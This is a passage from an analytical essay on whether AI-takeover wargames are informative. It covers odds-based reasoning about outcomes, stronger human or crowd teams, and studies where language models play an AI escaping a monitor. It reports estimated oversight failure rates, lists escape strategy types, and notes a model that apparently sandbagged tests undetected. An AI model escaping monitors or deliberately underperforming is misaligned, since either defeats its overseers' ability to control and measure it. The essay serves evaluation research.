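These calculations work only if people decide in advance what counts as a loss for the AI. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* reports that in the Washington exercise, the humans unplugged the AI around the world and still concluded that they had lost. If that outcome counts as a win for the AI, it's hard to think of one that wouldn't. The organisers could write down before play what would count as a loss and how often they would expect one under each hypothesis. If sceptics wrote down their own estimates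 too, both groups would know how much the result should change their views.

### Stronger human players

Losses would be more informative if the humans playing the AI were better at it. Suppose a strong team would win half of its games if takeover is easy and 10% if it is hard. A win would raise the probability that takeover is easy from 0.5 to 0.83, and a loss would lower it to 0.36. The weak player's loss in the table lowered it only to 0.49. The strong team's loss is better evidence because the team often finds the winning strategy when there is one.

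The simplest improvement is to use experienced players. Someone who has played the AI ten times will waste less of each half-hour round and will have seen several plans fail. But regular players also learn what the umpire tends to allow, which raises their win rate however hard takeover would really be. Pairing an experienced player with an unfamiliar umpire would be a better test.

A team of specialists, which might include a security engineer, a diplomat and someone who has run a company, would make up for some of the missing skills. The organisers could also give the AI side more time, perhaps a week to plan each round while the human side keeps its half hour. This would roughly substitute for the AI's greater speed, so a loss would be harder to blame on the team's limitations. It would also make wins less convincing, because humans facing a real AI would have more than half an hour too.

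One proposal is to let an online crowd play the AI, since a crowd would have more ideas than one player. If each of 200 volunteers had an independent 2% chance of thinking of a winning strategy, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of them did.

The crowd would then have to recognise the winning strategy among the suggestions. Two hundred people can produce hundreds of them in a round, and if they vote, they may choose the most exciting plan over the best one. Suppose that when somebody has suggested the winning strategy, the crowd picks it only a quarter of the time. Its overall chance of playing it falls to about 25%, which is still much better than one volunteer's 2%. A small group of experienced players could make the final choice while the crowd supplies ideas and checks details.

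A crowd is also bad at keeping secrets. Unless the organisers restricted who could join the human side, anyone could read its discussion. Copies of an AI might have the same problem if their developer could read their messages, but the organisers should decide deliberately how much the human side can see. A larger crowd would also make the umpire's job harder, with more unusual plans to judge in the same amount of time.

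### Language models in the role

A language model can play the AI far more often than any person can. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used language models for every role in a wargame about a fictional company close to building general AI. One model played the company's AI and tried to escape, another played the monitor and tried to stop it, and a third, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, was the narrator. In each of five simulated months, the two players sent the narrator five actions each. The narrator combined them into a story and told each player what it would have seen. At the end, the narrator decided whether the AI had escaped.

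The researchers ran 50 games for each pairing of models, enough to estimate win rates much better than a few exercises could. They compared each model's win rates with its general ability, measured by its rating on a public site where people vote for the better of two answers. More capable models did better as the monitor but hardly any better as the AI.

The stronger models didn't win more often, and Engels and colleagues suggest this may be because their strategies were similar to those of the weaker ones. When the narrator scored the games for eight broad types of strategy, the stronger and weaker models had roughly the same profiles. All the models were also from early 2025 or before, and even the strongest, a version of GPT-4o, was far behind the systems of late 2026.

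The narrator may be part of the explanation too. It brought the same invented scientist into 12% of the transcripts. If it judged escapes by how well they fitted the story, a cleverer plan would have had little advantage. The researchers told it to be strict and limited the number of actions, but the results did not change much. The result may therefore reflect this game more than the value of intelligence in a real escape.

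The AI side did not need to get better to win, because most of its advantage in this game came from the monitor's weakness. A loss by the AI might therefore show only that the monitor was good. Using ratings fitted to the results, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight would succeed only 9.4% of the time when the AI's general rating was 400 points above the first monitor's, even with the best number of intermediate monitors. In chess, a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.

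Engels and colleagues warn that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. A model that can describe a clever plan might be unable to carry it out, so the narrator's verdict is open to the same objection as a human umpire's.

Later work gives some evidence that the design of the game matters. In *AGI multi agent alignment simulation*, four language models each play the company that made them, in a race to develop AI. They choose from seven kinds of action, which use up limited stocks of computing power, money and influence. Newer models did better than older ones, as one would expect if fixed rules reward good planning more than a free-form story does. But the evidence is thin, because the runs lasted only three turns, the results still lacked a proper statistical analysis, and no model played a rogue AI. The players were also always truthful about their actions, which a rogue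 AI would not be.

The same project shows how much a model umpire's ability can matter. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as judges, they had trouble with the arithmetic needed to enforce resource limits. Switching to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem. The model that narrated the 2025 wargame was older than Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it had no budgets to check.

Language models can also hold back for reasons unrelated to ability. In the race simulation, changing how scores were weighted made the models either gather more resources or show more restraint. In the Arctic wargame run by the National Security Institute, the model playing Russia was told it would be penalized for escalation. It never made a direct nuclear threat, and the institute thinks the penalty was part of the reason. The experts also found that the model's moves were consistent from turn to turn but did not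 always build towards a clear outcome. A rogue AI played like that might lose because the model had no long-term plan, a weakness one would not expect in a superintelligence. The model did avoid one of the human player's handicaps, slowness. It answered so fast that some of the officers playing NATO felt under constant pressure.

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play the 2025 wargame, so the researchers left it out. This was sensible for measuring ability, because counting each refusal as a failed escape would have mistaken unwillingness for inability.

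Written reasoning can show whether a player considered a move and rejected it or never thought of it, which people often can't remember after a four-hour exercise. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports 21 simulated nuclear crises, with more than 300 turns, in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival superpowers. Each model had to reason in three stages that researchers could read afterwards. Because the models chose from a set range of options, from surrender to nuclear launch, their reasoning can't show whether they would have found a move that the game did not offer.

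A model might also lose on purpose. Since GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected in OpenAI's tests, a poor result from a model that capable may not reflect its real ability. Organisers could check whether the model plays better when they give it a strong reason to win, or when they present the same planning problem in a harmless setting, such as a business game.
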